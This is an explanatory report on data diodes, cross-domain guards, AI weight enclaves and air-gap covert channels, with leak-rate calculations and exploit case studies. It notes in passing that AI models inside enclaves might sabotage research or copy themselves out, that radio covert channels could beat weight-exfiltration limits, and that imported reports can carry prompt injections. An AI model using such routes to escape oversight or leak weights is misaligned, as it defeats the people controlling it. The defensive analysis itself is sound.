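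The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, makes it much harder for the secret side to leak information through the timing of acknowledgements. It stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay based on the secret side's average response time, so one slow response has little effect on the timing seen from outside. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, say that this limits the leak without reducing the flow of data. Some leakage remains because the secret side can still shift the average.

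It is difficult to calculate how much the Pump still leaks. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, a 1997 talk by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, called it "very hard to analyze". *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, by Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, was the first to model it, in certain situations, as a communication system with feedback. That was in 2010, 17 years after the design appeared.

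Ogurtsov and colleagues proposed a version with a simpler limit. Once every T seconds, the secret side sends out a single bit, which tells the sender to speed up or slow down. Malware cannot use that bit to leak more than 1/T bits per second. Like the diode's limit, this one holds however clever the attacker is, but it is not zero. Even with T set to ten seconds, a 256-bit key would get out in 43 minutes.

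This requires a large buffer or a slower link. One variant with a much smaller buffer achieved only 45% of the throughput of an ordinary store-and-forward system. A product sold as a data diode has a return channel if it returns acknowledgements from the far side, so an assessor should ask whether it does. If so, the vendor should be able to state the channel's capacity.

### What regulators and evaluators require

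NIST's guide to industrial security, as Waterfall quotes it, defines a unidirectional gateway as hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back", plus software that copies databases and imitates devices. Buyers can use this definition to check products that do everything in software, but it doesn't require anyone to use a gateway.

Story and den Besten note that the US nuclear regulator frequently mentions data diodes in its documents. Its Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes an acceptable design in which data flows only outwards from the two most protected levels of a plant's network, though an operator may propose another way to meet the underlying rule.

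New Zealand has the most specific requirements of the three. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a section of the country's information security manual, covers one-way gateways between government networks. If the more sensitive network is confidential, secret or top secret, the agency must use a high-assurance diode, even when the other network has the same classification. For a restricted network, a product evaluated at level EAL2 is enough. The GCSB also recommends monitoring how much data crosses, because a sudden change may indicate an attack.

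EAL levels come from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. They run from 1 to 7 and indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how strong it is. A buyer also has to check which parts of the product they examined. The OPSWAT diode that Fernández Otero describes was submitted for evaluation at EAL4, with a more demanding search for vulnerabilities than that level requires. He calls the evaluated item "a software component" of the product, although it also includes the modified optical modules. The evaluation excludes the web page and command-line tool that administrators use to configure the device, so a certificate would give no assurance about either.

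The document also assumes that administrators are honest, that the equipment is in a secure room and that no other link joins the two networks. Laboratory evaluators cannot confirm any of this for a particular site. Waterfall's brochure describes a customer's plant network as "100% secure", and Owl's brochure says its technology "cannot be compromised". Neither claim can be true of a whole site unless those assumptions hold, and even then harmful data can pass through the diode in the permitted direction.

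### Isolating the weights of AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines a security level for each. Thiergart and colleagues turned the highest level into a draft standard, which requires the weights to stay in enclaves, each inside a single building. The enclaves run only approved code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Anything too large for the rate-limited link travels on encrypted drives.

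A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so a limit that made its theft take at least ten years would let the enclave send out only about 25,000 bits per second. That is roughly 800 tokens of text per second, shared among all users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

The hardware limit holds however clever the attacker is, but the attacker may be able to reduce the number of bits they need to steal. If they can compress the model to a quarter of its size without ruining it, they need only two and a half years to extract it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train an imitation on the model's answers without stealing the weights.

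RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to the methods behind the models, which take up far less data than the weights. A new training method might fit on one page, about 25,000 bits, and cross the same link in a second. A speed limit that protects the weights is therefore almost useless for protecting these methods.

The limit also does not protect against sabotage. Training data has to enter the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. They also count the models as possible attackers that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. A physical limit is attractive against such a model because it works without anyone having to outwit the model. But people would still read the model's answers and act on them, so the model could influence the outside world without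 leaving the enclave.

Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, looks for gaps in current protection and offers basic recommendations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers where trained models would answer questions behind data diodes, with mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave as designed. Because questions must go in and answers must come out, the physics of a one-way link cannot protect the whole system, and its security depends heavily on those proofs.

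RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make such centres unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the technology ready to use today, but its proposed next step is detailed design and prototyping, which would be the first real test of how well the parts work together.

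## Inspecting content with cross-domain guards

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, but it doesn't filter out harmful files. A site that takes in documents from less trusted networks can add a cross-domain guard, which inspects or rewrites content before passing it on. Guards are a type of cross-domain solution. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), these products let organisations share information across physically, logically and administratively separated networks.

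Skill helps an attacker more against a guard than against a diode, because a guard has to read files that the attacker may have written.

### What a guard does to a file

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to bring a Word report into its secret network. A careful guard handles it in five steps:

1. It ends the network connection, takes out the file and discards everything else the sender transmitted. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) calls this a protocol break.
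2. It parses the file, which means working out where each paragraph, table and picture begins and ends.
3. It converts the content to a simpler format, such as plain text and uncompressed pictures.
4. It verifies that the simple version follows the rules of its format and makes sense to the program that will receive it.
5. It builds a new document from the verified version and sends it on over a new connection.

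The ministry's staff receive the same words in a different file. That file does not contain macros, which are small programs inside a document, unless the guard is set to copy them.

Some products only sanitise a file, removing the dangerous parts and leaving the rest as it was. The GCSB considers this less secure than conversion, and recommends converting content that crosses a boundary in either direction, including files packed inside other files. However, a converted spreadsheet may arrive without its formulas, and conversion doesn't work for signed software updates, which have to arrive unchanged.

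### How attackers took over two parsers

Formats such as PDF have gained features for decades, and one document can contain fonts, compressed pictures and other files, each with its own rules. A bug in the code that reads any of them can let an attacker use a malicious file to take control of the guard, which is connected to both networks.

Email gateways face the same danger. Barracuda, an American security company, sold a device that scanned attachments before they reached an organisation's mail server. From October 2022, attackers sent it archives, files that bundle other files. While unpacking an archive, the device put the names of the bundled files into a command for its own operating system without checking them properly, so the attackers could run their own commands by putting them in a file name.

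Mandiant, the security company that investigated, linked the attackers to China and thought they had made the emails look like spam so that nobody would examine them closely. The recipient did not have to open anything, because the scan ran the command. Barracuda discovered the attack in May 2023, about seven months after it began, and in June told customers to replace compromised devices even if they had installed the fix. An organisation without the scanner would not have been exposed to this attack.

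FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones, took far more skill. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on a Saudi activist's phone in 2021 and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero, Google's security research team, published an analysis of the attack that December.

The malicious file arrived in a message, named as a GIF, a format for short animations. The iPhone automatically redrew each incoming GIF as a new file so that it would loop forever. Its image software chose a decoder based on a file's contents and ignored its name. The file was really a PDF containing a picture in JBIG2, a format for scanned black-and-white pages. A flaw in the JBIG2 decoder let the file write outside the memory reserved for the picture.

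JBIG2 can combine shapes with logical operations such as AND and XOR. Once the file could reach other memory, it could apply those operations there. Such operations are enough to build any digital circuit, and the attackers combined more than 70,000 of them into a small computer that could add and compare 64-bit numbers. While the phone decoded a single picture, this computer searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic needed for the next stage of the attack.

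Attackers often have to learn where a program stores code and data in memory, because operating systems randomize the locations. On a connected machine, they can send a probe and study the reply. The FORCEDENTRY exploit was built skillfully enough to work out what it needed on the target device, without a reply. The vulnerability it used was in a file conversion step, and guards rely on conversion to make files safe.

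### Protecting the parser

One answer is to assume that attackers will take over the converter and to limit what they gain. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* describes the NCSC's older pattern for importing data, which takes this approach. A site transforms a complex file into a simple format, verifies that version's structure and meaning, and prevents code in it from running at the destination. If the converter sits outside the protected network, an attacker who controls it can only choose which simple file to send, which a much smaller program or circuit must then accept.

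The check can be simple for pictures. An uncompressed picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, with three one-byte colour values per pixel, takes up exactly 6,220,800 bytes. The verifier calculates the expected size from the stated dimensions and compares it with the length of the data. Any byte is a legal colour value, so the verifier has nothing else to interpret. A file like FORCEDENTRY might take over the converter, but it could deliver only coloured pixels to the other side. This protection depends on the verifier being correct, and the design is practical only if people can do their work with simple formats.

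Designers can also build the verifier as a fixed circuit. Incoming data may exploit a flaw in a program to make it run the attacker's instructions, but a fixed circuit has no instructions to redirect. Becrypt (2026), a British supplier, uses hardware to check that each message is well-formed XML, a text format that labels every piece of data. A second stage checks whether the content makes sense for the receiving application. BAE Systems' *Cloud burst securing data cross domains* describes a similar move from software on ordinary servers to FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits. An attacker who could load a new configuration would control the check, so an assessor should ask who can load one and from which network.

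The NCSC treats hardware verification as a minimum. It does not count a diode followed by software parsers on the trusted side as a cross-domain design, because the attacker's file reaches the software before any hardware has checked its structure. But it accepts diodes for importing data that is hard to inspect, such as network logs, into an isolated monitoring system. It also advises decoding any data hidden inside a field and checking the result, since checking the field's length does little to verify its contents.

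A hardware check for well-formed XML is enough only if the receiving program can safely handle every well-formed message. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude found a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The hardware check would stop an attack on that flaw only if the attacking file was malformed.

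### Several filters in a row

Guards between classified US networks must meet rules known as Raise the Bar, which the NSA introduced in 2018. The detailed rules are not public, but suppliers usually summarise them as requiring redundant filters that are used on every transfer, implemented independently of each other and impossible to bypass. Apple's experience shows why the last requirement matters. It had already built a locked-down compartment for reading messages, but the step that redrew GIFs ran outside it.

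How much redundancy helps depends on the attacker's skill and on whether the filters share flaws. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a file must get past three filters and the attacker has the same chance of beating each one.

| Chance of defeating one filter | Three filters with unrelated flaws | Three filters with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
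| 90% | 73% | 90% |

An attacker with a 10% chance of defeating any one filter has a 0.1% chance of defeating three unrelated ones. If the chance per filter rises to 90%, the chance of defeating all three rises to about 73%, which is 729 times as high. Extra filters therefore protect very well against moderately skilled attackers but poorly against the best.

Flaws are also less independent than is assumed in the middle column. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. Although the students had worked separately, their programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. Filters from rival companies may even contain the same free software library, so an assessor should ask each supplier for a list of the libraries it uses.

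Some sites also open suspicious files on a test machine and watch what they do. The TechRadar opinion piece *Rethinking secure file transfer for a cross-domain world*, by an executive at OPSWAT, which sells such products, recommends this for catching malware that ordinary scans miss. This can miss malware that waits for a particular target, as can testing updates on a copy of the network.

### The NCSC's 2026 architecture

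In May 2026 the NCSC published a new approach to cross-domain design. Its introduction, reposted as Cyber Exchange's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. The guidance is for organisations whose attackers can develop or obtain zero-days and chain several attacks.

Designers start from the data flows the organisation needs, then build a pipeline of functions for each. According to Digital Watch, the approach covers documents, video calls and requests between programs. For a document, one machine might convert the file, hardware at the boundary might check it, and the destination might open it in a program that cannot run macros. For each stage, an assessor can then ask what an attacker who controlled it could do to the next.

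The new guidance has six design principles. The earlier set had 13, each describing protection against one type of attack, and UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported that assessors were to measure a product against all 13. The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026) says the NCSC no longer recommends the earlier principles for new end-to-end architectures. They remain part of its assurance scheme for now.

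The NCSC is also retiring its import and export patterns and will replace them over time. It was still consulting industry in the autumn, when techUK's *Cross domain* (2026) advertised a briefing on the approach for 1 October. Glasswall and Everfox have both cited the older documents in marketing their products. Such a product may still follow a sound sequence of steps, but a buyer has to examine the data's whole path, including the machines on either side.

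### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Attacking a parser requires finding a flaw and then writing a file that exploits it. AI models have become good at both. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The review combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring how well a model builds exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

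The review found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but a sharp rise in spending on the search could explain much of the increase. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Progress in building exploits matters more for guards, because a file sent into an isolated network may have to work on the first try. If the guard uses a free library or a product on open sale, AI can practise on a copy of the parser. OpenAI's newer models, which broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, are probably better still at this. But the attacker has to know which parser and version the guard uses, and a circuit that checks only the length of a picture may have no flaws.

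Defenders can use the same models to search their own code. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. A mathematical proof can avoid some of this work by ruling out a whole class of flaws.

Such proofs used to take years. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 free software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work.

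The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Testing can cover only a tiny share of possible files. Even at a million files a second, trying every six-byte file would take about nine years. The researchers automatically turned each test into a mathematical statement about all inputs up to a set size, and Claude wrote the proof. A program called Rocq then checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude or read the roughly 180 million lines of proof.

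Each proof establishes that a particular compiled test program, given any input under 64 MB, will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out much of this scope, which has several limits:

- The proofs cover 239 test programs, about two for each library. They do not cover parts of a library that those programs never use.
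- The test programs run one thread of work at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when several threads interact.
- The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and rely on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. The same library compiled for an Intel chip is different code.
- In some cases Claude first corrected flaws in the library, and the proof applies only to the corrected version.
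- A program that finishes normally can still produce the wrong output.

FORCEDENTRY exploited a memory error, so a proof of this kind for the iPhone's JBIG2 decoder would have ruled it out. Such a proof would not have helped Barracuda, whose device ran the attackers' commands without crashing or misusing memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Barracuda's flaw fits, because a file name should never act as a command. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. When Anthropic tested four ways of using AI to find them, the simplest methods worked best, and attackers can use those too.

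Proofs can also show that code behaves correctly, if somebody specifies exactly what correct behaviour is. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published specification. Writing such a specification is much harder for a format as complex as Word.

Guards are unusually well suited to proofs because their designers can enforce the conditions a proof assumes. A guard can reject files over 64 MB, handle one file at a time and run on a RISC-V processor. Under those conditions, the proof's guarantee, much like a diode's, would not depend on the attacker's skill. For guards that run parsers without such proofs on ordinary servers, AI's growing ability to build exploits probably favours the attacker.

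### Documents that pass every check

A perfect parser can check that a document is well formed, but not that its contents are true. Suppose a pumping station imports its pressure settings through a guard that accepts any value from 2 to 8 bar. An attacker who controls the sending computer can set the pressure to 2 bar one minute and 8 the next. Every message passes the guard, and each change causes a pressure surge in the pipes. A guard that keeps a record of earlier messages could limit how fast the setting changes, but only if its designer had thought of that danger.

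False information is harder to catch. A maintenance bulletin may give a plausible but wrong setting for a relief valve, and no format rule will detect the error. An engineer has to check the setting against the manufacturer's manual or call someone who knows.

An AI model may also read the imported content. Osborne Clarke notes that Britain's data protection regulator warns of malicious instructions in content that an AI processes. If an isolated network uses a model to summarise imported reports, an attacker can put instructions for the model in a report, and the guard will treat them as ordinary text. Operators can limit the damage by preventing any model that reads imported text from changing files or sending commands.

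Malware can also hide secrets in documents that staff have good reason to send out. The uncompressed picture in the earlier example has 6,220,800 colour values. Changing the last bit of each makes no visible difference and can hide 777,600 bytes, enough for 24,300 keys of 256 bits. A guard can randomise those bits, but the malware can then use higher bits or repeat its message across many pixels.

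Text has less room for hidden data, but enough for a cryptographic key. Malware can send out a whole 256-bit key by choosing between two interchangeable words, such as "big" and "large", at 256 places in a long report. A guard could destroy the hidden key by rewording the report, but would risk changing its meaning. A human reviewer would find nothing wrong with the report, so a site should keep its keys off the computers on which people write documents for release.

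## Measuring how fast malware can leak data by radio, sound, heat and light

Equipment at a site that lets no documents, discs or drives out still emits sound, light, heat and radio waves. Malware can deliberately vary these emissions to create a covert channel. The transmitter is any component the malware can control, the signal usually travels through the air, and the receiver is any device near enough to pick it up. The speeds of such channels range from a few bits an hour to millions of bits a second.

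### The limit on any channel

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a channel with ordinary random noise can carry data almost without error:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the channel can use, which limits how quickly the signal can change. S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power there.

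Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity if S/N stays the same. Doubling the signal's power helps much less when the signal is already strong. If the signal is about 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, each hertz of bandwidth can carry ten bits per second, and doubling the power raises that to 11. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity is roughly proportional to the signal's power.

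Distance affects a channel's capacity most at long range. In open space, doubling the receiver's distance from the computer cuts the signal's power to a quarter. Close to the computer, this might reduce capacity from ten bits per second per hertz to eight, but far away it reduces capacity by three quarters.

### How malware makes a one or a zero

BitWhisper, a method from 2015, uses heat. Malware makes a computer do heavy calculations, and temperature sensors in a second computer about 40 cm away detect the warmth. A rise in temperature can represent a one and no rise a zero. The machines must cool between signals, so BitWhisper sends only one to eight bits per hour, according to a comparison in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026). The method suits offices where an isolated computer and an internet-connected one share a desk.

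Sound is faster. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) sent data from a computer's speakers to a smartwatch, using a tone of 18.5 kHz for a zero and 19.5 kHz for a one. Most adults cannot hear either tone. An app on the watch measured which tone was stronger in each time slot. Guri reports speeds of up to 50 bits per second at more than 6 metres. But with a laptop transmitting at that speed, the watch received nothing usable at 8 metres and made no errors at 9. All the error rates are multiples of one in 24, which suggests that each test covered only a few dozen bits.

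Removing the speakers stops SmartAttack but not every acoustic channel. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) uses the screen to produce sound. White pixels draw more power than black ones, so a pattern of black and white stripes makes the current rise and fall as the screen redraws line by line. This makes coils and capacitors inside the monitor vibrate, and narrower stripes produce a higher note. A phone or laptop about 2 metres away can receive data at 5 to 20 bits per second.

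Anyone looking at the screen would see the stripes. Malware can make them nearly black, but that cut the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1,000. The malware can also wait until the office is empty, but staff will probably have taken their phones home by then, so the attacker needs a receiver that stays in the room overnight.

A security camera can pick up data leaked through a computer's screen. In *BRIGHTNESS*, Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2020) changed the red part of every pixel by up to 3%, too little for a person to notice. Software recovered the data by comparing the frames of a video recording. A security camera or webcam received 5 to 10 bits per second without errors from as far as 9 metres, the longest distance the room allowed. A phone received one bit per second from 1.5 metres. This channel works while somebody is using the computer, and an attacker who can get the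 recordings from the site's own camera can use that camera as the receiver.

Choi and colleagues described the newest of these methods, SPECTER, in October 2026. Their malware switches a USB device on and off, or tells the computer to suspend it. If a phone is charging from the computer, an app on the phone reads "charging" as a one and "not charging" as a zero, at about one bit every four or five seconds. On a Windows laptop, a mouse's light carried one bit per second to anyone who could see it, though the mouse stopped working whenever the light went out. The researchers got no usable signal from a keyboard or a headset adapter, and none from any of the five accessories they tried on a Linux computer. They could detect the switching by radio, but only with an antenna touching the cable. They did not measure error rates.

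### From 480 bits per second to 8.1 million

Radio channels are the fastest, and three attacks on the same component, the video cable, show how much they have improved. The first, *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014), displayed patterns of black and white pixels that made the cable radiate in the FM broadcast band. A nearby phone with an FM radio received the signal. The radio chip passes only sound to the phone's software, so the attack encoded each byte as two simultaneous tones, one of 16 low notes and one of 16 high notes, which gave a combination for each of the 256 possible bytes. The fastest transmissions reached 60 bytes, or 480 bits, per second, and the range was 1 to 7 metres.

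Eleven years later, in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) shaped the cable's radiation into valid LoRa signals. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio system that connects devices such as environmental sensors. Its receivers, called gateways, are common in cities, and some are open to anyone. An attacker could use somebody else's gateway to pass the stolen data on over the internet. The top speed was 21.6 kbit/s, measured at up to 10 metres without loss. At about 1.2 kbit/s, the range was 87.5 metres. A software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer can tune and program, reached 132 metres at 180 bit/s. The pixel patterns that produce the signals are conspicuous, so the malware turns off the monitor while the cable keeps transmitting.

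*TrojPix*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes malware that leaks data through an HDMI cable's radiation without displaying a conspicuous pattern. The computer represents each pixel's red, green and blue values as eight-bit numbers and converts each number into a ten-bit code before sending it over the cable. Changing the lowest bit of the blue value, from 200 to 201 for example, makes no visible difference to the colour but can change several bits of the code, and therefore the strength of the cable's radiation. The malware alters a run of neighbouring pixels to send a one and leaves the run unchanged to send a zero.

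A standard screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, refreshed 60 times a second, displays about 124 million pixels each second. At the peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second, each bit takes up about 15 pixels. For longer distances, the malware can brighten the pixels in one row and darken those in the next. The changes cancel out to the eye but reinforce each other in the radio signal. The malware also spreads each block of data over many rows, so a burst of interference damages only a small part of each block, which the receiver can repair.

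Fifty volunteers compared the screen with and without TrojPix running, and none saw a difference. The malware needs no administrator rights. It worked with all 12 monitors and 15 cables that Zhang and colleagues tried, and a 30 cm concrete wall barely affected transmission at 10 metres.

The peak rate and the maximum range of 208 metres in the paper's summary come from different tests. The researchers measured 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 metres, with the receiver taking 20 million samples a second. At 208 metres, outdoors, they recovered one complete packet. Before error correction, the receiver got 99.2% of bits right at 20 metres and 91% at 120 metres. If the errors fall at random, the best possible correction would leave about 93% of the transmission available for data at 20 metres and 56% at 120.

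Zhang and colleagues took 41.6 seconds to send a real 10 MB file over 10 metres, a rate of about 2 Mbit/s. That is the rate the method has achieved with files, though a better receiver could probably approach 8.1 Mbit/s. Even 2 Mbit/s required a laboratory radio, an amplifier and a directional antenna. They also tested interference from only three other monitors, whereas a large office may have hundreds.

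Much of the increase in data rate since 2014 comes from the receiver. The phone's radio chip limited AirHopper to about 10 kHz of sound, while TrojPix's receiver covered about 20 MHz, 2,000 times as much bandwidth. The rate rose about 17,000-fold, so bandwidth alone could account for most of the increase. The newer receiver is harder to get near the computer, because an employee may carry a phone past it every day but is unlikely to bring in a directional antenna.

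The table gives the best published figures for each channel. The highest rate and longest range often come from different tests. The rights listed for BitWhisper, PIXHELL, SmartAttack and AirHopper are inferred from what the malware has to do.

| Channel | Highest rate | Longest range | Rights the malware needs | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper (heat) | 8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | Ordinary user | Sensors in a neighbouring computer |
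| SPECTER (USB power) | 1 bit/s | Line of sight | Administrator | Charging phone, camera, observer, or antenna on the cable |
| BRIGHTNESS (light) | 10 bit/s | 9 m | Administrator, to install a driver | Security camera, webcam or phone |
| PIXHELL (sound) | 20 bit/s | About 2 m | Ordinary user | Phone or laptop |
| SmartAttack (sound) | 50 bit/s | Over 6 m | Ordinary user | Infected smartwatch |
| AirHopper (radio) | 480 bit/s | 7 m | Ordinary user | Infected phone with an FM radio |
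| TEMPEST-LoRa (radio) | 21.6 kbit/s | 132 m | Ordinary user | LoRa gateway or software-defined radio |
| TrojPix (radio) | 8.1 Mbit/s | 208 m | Ordinary user | Software-defined radio with a directional antenna |

### How long a leak takes

Dividing the size of the data by the rate gives the shortest possible time for a leak.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 10 MB file | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour (BitWhisper) | 32 hours | 1,100 years | 114 million years |
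| 0.2 bit/s (SPECTER with a phone) | 21 minutes | 13 years | 1.3 million years |
| 20 bit/s (PIXHELL) | 13 seconds | 46 days | 12,700 years |
| 1 kbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 22 hours | 250 years |
| 21.6 kbit/s (TEMPEST-LoRa) | 0.01 seconds | 1 hour | 12 years |
| 8.1 Mbit/s (TrojPix) | Under 0.001 seconds | 10 seconds | 11 days |

Actual transmissions take longer. PIXHELL, for example, sends data in 48-bit packets, and only 32 of those bits carry stolen information. A key therefore needs eight packets and takes 19 seconds instead of 13. Most of these channels also have no way to confirm that data arrived, so a cautious attacker would have the malware send everything more than once.

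Even so, all of these channels are fast enough to leak a cryptographic key unless the site changes its keys often. BitWhisper would take more than a day to leak a key, so a key replaced daily would expire first, but SPECTER would need only 21 minutes.

TrojPix has weakened the assumption that large files are safe from covert channels. If the malware transmitted only while the office was empty, for 14 hours a night, it would leak a terabyte in about 20 nights at its peak rate, or 80 at the rate achieved in the real file transfer. Somebody would have to keep an antenna pointed at the monitor throughout.

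Malware could also use a monitor inside an AI developer's enclave to get round the limit on outgoing data that is meant to protect a model's weights. TrojPix sent a real file at 80 times the 25,000 bits per second that such a limit might allow. Servers can run without monitors, so the simplest precaution is to disconnect the monitors, but other parts still radiate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used a computer's memory to send 300,000 bits per second over 3 metres, which would leak a terabyte in about ten months.

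### Whether spies use these channels

The main argument against worrying about covert channels is that an attacker must already have malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. A USB drive, which all the malware in ESET's survey used, would often be easier because it can carry gigabytes at a time and needs no antenna. Guri acknowledges this in the PIXHELL paper but argues that attackers might turn to covert channels at sites that forbid or tightly control such drives.

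The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no agency has used a covert channel of this kind. How weak depends on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed and published. For an assessor who starts with a 50% estimate that some agency has used one, the lack of reports lowers the estimate only to 44% if such an operation would have become public one time in five. If it would have become public four times in five, the estimate falls to 17%.

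There are good reasons to assume the lower likelihood of discovery. Isolated computers do not send reports to security companies, a radio signal leaves no file on a drive, and the attacker keeps the receiver. But the code that produces the signal has to be on the computer, where it can be found. Researchers have analyzed many families of air-gap malware, and ESET's survey would have counted one that leaked data by radio or sound if anyone had found it.

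Intelligence agencies have taken an interest in such leaks. An NSA document, partly declassified in 1999, defines the code word TEAPOT as the study and control of emanations that an enemy deliberately provokes. The agency also hid radios in USB plugs to communicate across air gaps. A purpose-built transmitter is stronger and more reliable than a video cable, but somebody has to install it.

The best-known report of a covert channel in actual use came in 2013, when the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said that malware he called "badBIOS" had infected his computers and was passing data between them by ultrasound, through their speakers and microphones. Other specialists found nothing abnormal in files he released, and nobody has independently confirmed that the malware existed.

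In the same year, the German researchers Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz sent 20 bits per second between laptops over 19.7 metres using near-ultrasonic sound, and relayed messages from one laptop to the next. Their experiment proved that malware could communicate the way Ruiu described, but it is not evidence that his computers were doing so.

Most sites should control USB drives before they address covert channels. Covert channels should come first at a site that already lets no storage devices out, because a spy would have to use the routes that remain.

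### Sending commands in

Most covert channels carry data outwards, but a few also carry it inwards. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of the field, describes AIR-Jumper, which uses security cameras that see infrared light. An attacker outside flashes an infrared lamp at a camera, and malware on the camera's network decodes the flashes from its pictures. The malware can reply by switching the camera's own infrared lights on and off. BitWhisper can also work in both directions, since each computer can heat the other. Other researchers have proposed infecting a building's air-conditioning controls, which are often online, and varying the temperature to broadcast messages to every computer in a room.

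None of these methods can infect a clean computer. A temperature sensor records a number and a camera records a picture, so a message hidden in either has no effect unless malware already on the computer decodes it. An attacker still needs a drive, an update or a person to get the first malware onto the machine.

A channel that carries commands to the malware could restore much of what an air gap takes away from an attacker, because the attacker can react to what the malware finds. A command of 100 characters takes 40 seconds to send at 20 bits per second. If the malware has 256 prepared plans, selecting one takes only eight bits, which even heat could deliver in an hour. With a channel in each direction, the attacker could try something, read the result and adjust, as an intruder on a connected network does. The slow rate would limit the number of practical attempts, which would hinder exploring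 an unfamiliar plant more than choosing when to strike.

### What better signal processing can gain

Shannon's formula gives a rough estimate of how far these channels run below their maximum data rates. In the SmartAttack tests, the signal at 1 metre was about 600 times as powerful as the noise when the speaker sent 50 bits per second. If the two tones occupy about 1 kHz of bandwidth, the capacity is about 9,200 bits per second, more than 180 times the rate Guri achieved. TrojPix's signal at 20 metres was about 30 times as powerful as the noise. Over a bandwidth of 20 MHz, that gives a capacity of roughly 100 Mbit/s, or 12 times the published peak rate.

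These estimates are optimistic, because echoes distort sound in a real room and pixel changes too small to see cannot produce every kind of radio signal. They still show that published rates depend on what the researchers tried, so an assessor should not treat those rates as physical limits. A more skilled attacker could use more tones at once, correct errors more efficiently or adapt the signal to the noise in a particular room. AI models could probably help with all three, since an attacker can buy the same type of monitor as the target's and practise on it.

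A skilled attacker can also extend the range by sending data more slowly. A receiver that adds up repeated copies of a signal strengthens it relative to random noise, because the signal is the same each time and the noise is not. At ten times the distance in open space, the signal has a hundredth of the power, so the receiver needs about 100 copies to detect it as clearly. A channel that carried 1,000 bits per second would then carry 10, still enough to leak a 256-bit key in 26 seconds.

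No amount of processing can raise the data rate above the channel's capacity. Heat is the clearest example. Suppose a neighbouring computer's temperature can follow only changes slower than one cycle in 1,000 seconds, a bandwidth of 0.001 hertz. Even if the signal were 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the channel could carry only 36 bits per hour. An attacker could leak data faster only by changing the equipment or the distance.

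The attacks also still need a receiver, but a skilled attacker can sometimes provide one without sending anyone to the site. AirHopper needs an infected phone, SmartAttack an infected watch and BRIGHTNESS a camera whose recordings the attacker can read. An attacker may be able to break into all of these over the internet, and TEMPEST-LoRa may not require a break-in if an open gateway is nearby. If a site allows such devices within range, a skilled attacker can therefore collect the leaked data remotely instead of sending someone with a radio.

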